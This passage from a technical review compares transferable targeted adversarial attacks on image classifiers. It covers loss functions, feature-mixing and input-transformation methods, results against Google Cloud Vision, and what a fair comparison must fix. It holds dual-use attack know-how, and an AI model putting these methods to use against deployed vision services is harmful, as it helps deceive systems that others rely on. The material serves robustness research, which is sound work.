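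| Target's original rank | Cross-entropy, original test | Cross-entropy, repeat | Logit loss, original test | Logit loss, repeat | Gap, repeat | Angle, repeat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 77.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 83.2% | 81.7% | 89.1% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 26.9% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 61.3% | 80.3% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 23.7% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 51.6% | 79.2% |
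| 800th | 37.0% | 16.7% | 65.1% | 64.9% | 43.1% | 76.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 52.4% | 23.0% | 66.3% |

The Logit results differ by at most 1.9 points between the original test and the repeat, but the cross-entropy results differ by 12.5 to 22.8 points. Cross-entropy beat the Logit loss in the original test when the target was the runner-up, but did worse at every rank in the repeat. The evidence that cross-entropy is the better loss for easy targets therefore comes from a single experiment.

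Weng and colleagues give no reason for the disagreement, but their other results narrow down the possible causes. If the targets assigned in the usual test set are spread across the ranks, success on them should be close to success on 500th-ranked targets. The original paper's results for cross-entropy were close, at 42.6% and 43.1%. In the repeat, cross-entropy reached 42.7% on the assigned targets but only 23.7% on 500th-ranked ones. Success with the gap also fell, from 76.5% to 51.6%, while results for the Logit loss, T = 5 and the angle changed by 2 percentage points or less.

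Something in the repeat therefore seems to have hurt only cross-entropy and the gap. Omitting the usual momentum normalisation could do this, since it would weaken cross-entropy's later steps and let near-ties dominate under the gap, but would cause neither problem for the Logit loss. The paper reports no such change, so this is only a guess, but the gap's 23.0% on last-ranked targets may reflect the set-up as well as the loss.

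The rank test also shows differences between objectives that score about the same in the usual test. The angle loss and the temperature-scaled loss with T = 5 were within a percentage point of each other on the assigned targets, but on last-ranked targets the angle loss reached 66.3% and the temperature-scaled loss 58.8%.

### Google Cloud Vision

Both groups also tested Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. Zhao and colleagues took 100 images that the service labelled correctly and attacked them using all four networks as surrogates. They counted a targeted success if the target appeared anywhere in the list, and an untargeted success if the original class was missing. Because the service's labels differ from ImageNet's, they treated classes with similar meanings as the same. Weng and colleagues followed this protocol with 100 randomly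 selected images.

| Test | Loss | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Original | Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Original | Po+Trip | 8% | 44% |
| Original | Logit loss | 18% | 51% |
| Repeat | Logit loss | 16% | 51% |
| Repeat | T = 5 | 15% | 53% |
| Repeat | Gap | 12% | 42% |

With 100 images, a result of 16% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 24%. The 11-image difference between cross-entropy and the Logit loss is larger than chance would usually produce, but the differences among the three losses in the repeat are not. An experimenter would need roughly 1,200 images per loss to detect a true difference between 12% and 16% four times out of five, assuming each loss is tested on a separate set of images. The tests support the Logit loss over cross-entropy outside the usual research networks.

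### Changing the loss or changing its companions

An experiment can separate the effect of the loss from that of the methods used with it by varying each while holding the other fixed. Weng and colleagues did this in 2024 by running the Logit loss and normalised calibration with each of seven accompanying methods. All the attacks used momentum and gradient smoothing. The table gives average targeted success over sixteen networks.

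| Companion | ResNet-50, Logit loss | ResNet-50, normalised | Inception-v3, Logit loss | Inception-v3, normalised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random resizing (DI) | 24.7% | 25.7% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
| Resizing, then shrinking back (RDI) | 34.8% | 37.7% | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| RDI with darkened copies of the image (SI) | 47.5% | 47.2% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| RDI with gradients from nearby images (VT) | 44.5% | 48.3% | 12.5% | 12.6% |
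| RDI with other images blended in (Admix) | 42.2% | 45.7% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| Rendering on 3D objects (ODI) | 53.7% | 56.6% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| RDI with clean feature mixup (CFM) | 58.2% | 62.4% | 27.8% | 27.9% |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, replacing the Logit loss with normalised calibration added 1.0 point under DI and 4.2 points under clean feature mixup. Keeping the Logit loss and replacing DI with clean feature mixup added 33.5 points. Only part of that gain comes from mixing, because the last row also uses RDI, which added 10.1 points by itself. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, changing the method paired with the loss added up to 19.8 points, while changing the loss added at most 0.6.

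Excluding the surrogate, ResNet-50, from these averages lowers the Logit loss to 19.8% with DI and 55.5% with clean feature mixup. The gap between the two, which is the companion method's contribution, grows to about 36 points.

The smallest gains from the loss are hard to distinguish from noise. The same paper reports normalised calibration with RDI twice, and the two averages differ by 1.0 point for the robust ResNet-50 (60.6% and 59.6%) and by 0.8 points for DenseNet-121. The 1.0-point gain under DI is no larger than these differences. The gains of 3 to 4 points under stronger companion methods are more convincing, especially as similar gains appeared with DenseNet-121 and the robust ResNet-50.

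Darkened copies are the exception, since normalised calibration slightly lowered success with them on all four surrogates. Weng and colleagues suggest that reducing the pixel values changes the size of the features. The normalised divisor would not correct for this because it does not scale with the logits.

This comparison understates how much a loss can matter, because both losses in it are good ones. With ordinary random resizing, replacing cross-entropy with the Logit loss raised transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 by 30 points. But a good loss achieves almost nothing without an input transformation. In their 2026 version of *S4ST*, Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with only momentum and gradient smoothing and averaged 0.8% over fourteen victims, even with cross-entropy rescaled by the gap. How much the loss contributes therefore depends on the transformation, and vice versa.

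### How feature mixing works

Clean feature mixup, which Junyoung Byun and colleagues introduced in 2023, disturbs the surrogate while the attack runs. It first stores the inner-layer features of unaltered images. At each iteration it selects some of the deeper layers at random, each with a probability of 0.1, and replaces their features z by

z′ = (1 − α) ⊙ z + α ⊙ z_c

where z_c holds the stored features of a randomly chosen clean image, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and α contains a random mixing ratio between 0 and 0.75 for each channel. The attack then computes its gradient through the altered network. To keep raising the target logit, the perturbation has to produce target features strong enough to survive competition from another image's content. The loss itself does not change, and in these experiments it is usually the Logit loss.

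Weng and colleagues also modified the stored features in the same 2024 paper. They arrange a layer's features as a matrix, find its largest component by singular value decomposition, and subtract it before mixing, because they reason that this component contributes most to the surrogate's own prediction. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the Logit loss, this raised average success over ten convolutional networks from 74.6% to 75.4%. Replacing the Logit loss with normalised calibration raised it to 80.6%, so here the new loss added 5.2 percentage points and the new form of mixing added 0.8.

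Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, argue that random clean features are not the most effective disturbance. Their method (FTM) also learns a small disturbance for each deep layer:

1. It adds the learned disturbance to the layer's features, scaled to 1% of their length.
2. It mixes in clean features at the randomly selected layers, as before.
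3. It computes the gradient of the Logit loss with respect to both the image and the disturbances, in a single backward pass.
4. It changes the image to lower the loss and the disturbances at the selected layers to raise it. The other disturbances carry over to the next iteration.

The image therefore has to succeed against a surrogate that is continually adjusted to resist it. A variant, FTM-E, attacks two separately disturbed copies of the surrogate at once. The table gives average targeted success for attacks that all used RDI and the Logit loss. The first average in each pair includes the surrogate.

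| Method | ResNet-50 to ten convolutional networks | ResNet-50 to five transformers | Inception-v3 to ten convolutional networks | Inception-v3 to five transformers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RDI only | 49.4% | 5.7% | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| Clean feature mixup | 74.6% | 21.8% | 39.2% | 8.9% |
| FTM | 77.4% | 26.7% | 42.4% | 11.5% |
| FTM-E | 79.5% | 29.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% |

Most of the improvement came from mixing in clean features. Learning the disturbances added 3 to 5 points, about as much as normalised calibration added to clean feature mixup in attacks from ResNet-50. The mixing also has to be moderate. When Liang and colleagues mixed clean features into every eligible layer at every iteration, the surrogate's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 3.8% and the attack almost always failed.

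### Stronger input transformations

Everywhere Attack, by Zeng, Cui and colleagues, divides the image into small regions and aims at the target class in each one. A victim model may rely on a different part of the image than the surrogate does, so the method tries to place evidence for the target in whichever part the victim uses. It does not require a particular loss, and the experiments include both cross-entropy and the Logit loss.

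S4ST instead relies mainly on changes of scale. Liu and colleagues use cross-entropy rescaled by the gap and transform the image at each iteration as follows:

1. They apply one random change: a flip, or a shift in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.
2. They divide the image into six blocks.
3. With a probability of 0.9 for each block, they pick a random scale between 1/1.7 and 1.7. They shrink and pad the block if the scale is below 1, and enlarge a random crop of it if the scale is above 1.

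The comparison used the same loss, surrogate (ResNet-50) and number of iterations (900) for every transformation. Average success over the fourteen victim models was 22.4% with DI, 27.3% with RDI, 58.1% with ODI and 83.0% with S4ST. Scaling the whole image, one of S4ST's three parts, reached 58.2% on its own. Adding only the random changes raised this to 76.8%, and adding only the blocks raised it to 74.3%.

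Liu and colleagues attribute the success of scaling to how image classifiers are usually trained. Most learn from randomly cropped and resized photographs, so they recognise a class at many sizes. A perturbation that works at many sizes on the surrogate can also work on the victim because both models share this ability.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested more than one hundred transfer attacks, some of them targeted, under common settings. The targeted attacks ran for 300 iterations on the usual 1,000 images, with a step size of 1.6 and a perturbation limit of 16. The attacks in the table below used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences as victims.

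The middle column gives the average over the seven undefended victims, calculated from the published rates. The published averages also include the surrogate and the five defences, and on four of those defences every attack in the table succeeded less than 3% of the time.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Seven undefended victims | Published average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 6.4% | 11.6% |
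| Feature fine-tuning (FFT) | 97.3% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Logit calibration | 56.5% | 14.4% | 14.5% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| Everywhere Attack | 99.8% | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% | 56.6% |

On the undefended victims, the Logit loss succeeded more than twice as often as Po+Trip. Po+Trip's published average is nearly as high, largely because it includes a perfect score on the surrogate. The best attack in the table, L2T, is an input transformation designed for untargeted attacks.

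Wang and colleagues conclude that objectives using inner layers, among which they count Po+Trip and FFT, consistently beat those using the final logits. Their results support this only for clean feature mixup, and Po+Trip uses only logits. They also list clean feature mixup as an objective function, but it changes the surrogate's features and still needs a loss, so its large lead over the Logit loss does not show that one loss is better than another.

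The Logit loss's 57.2% on the surrogate is surprising, since the same loss reached 98% on ResNet-50 in Weng and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The newer torchvision weights they recommend may be responsible, if other classes' logits rise too strongly along with the target's on that network. Logit calibration scored almost the same, but Wang and colleagues do not specify which version they tested. Until someone explains these low rates, the benchmark is weak evidence about either loss.

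### What a fair comparison must fix

Each attack should run until its transfer rate levels off. In Liang and colleagues' test from ResNet-50 to Inception-v4, darkened copies gave the best results early on, but FTM later overtook them. Computing time can also differ between attacks that run for the same number of iterations. For 300 iterations on ResNet-50, RDI took 1.23 seconds per image, clean feature mixup 1.39 and gradients from nearby images 7.16.

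**Tuning.** A fair comparison uses the companion method at the same strength under every loss and tunes baselines as much as new methods. Liu and colleagues raised DI's success rate from 22.4% to 36.6% by changing only its settings, a bigger gain than normalised calibration brought with any companion method. Losses with adjustable settings can also benefit from tuning. With truncated features and ResNet-50 as the surrogate, normalised calibration averaged 76.9% at T = 1 and 81.8% at T = 5, compared with 75.4% for the Logit loss. Choosing T from results on the victim models uses information that a real attacker lacks. Liu and colleagues avoided this by choosing S4ST's settings on the surrogate alone, according to how well the altered images survived further transformations.

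Papers that compare losses should specify the exact weights of the surrogate network. They should exclude success on the surrogate from the transfer average and report results for each victim network alongside that average.

**Images and targets.** A comparison should use the same images, targets and perturbation limit for every loss, and it should include low-ranked targets. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving the altered images as ordinary image files before testing them, because some studies test unrounded pixel values that such files cannot hold. Attacks under the same limit can still change an image by different amounts overall. Liu and colleagues therefore report the average Euclidean length of the perturbations, which was nearly the same for the transformations they compared.

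**Momentum and arithmetic.** Papers should state whether the attack normalises its momentum and what numerical precision it uses.

With 1,000 images, sampling error makes a success rate near 50% uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction. Because the losses attack the same images, counting the images on which only one loss succeeds is more precise than comparing the two success rates. Random transformations also make results vary between runs, so a difference of only a point or two requires repeated runs.
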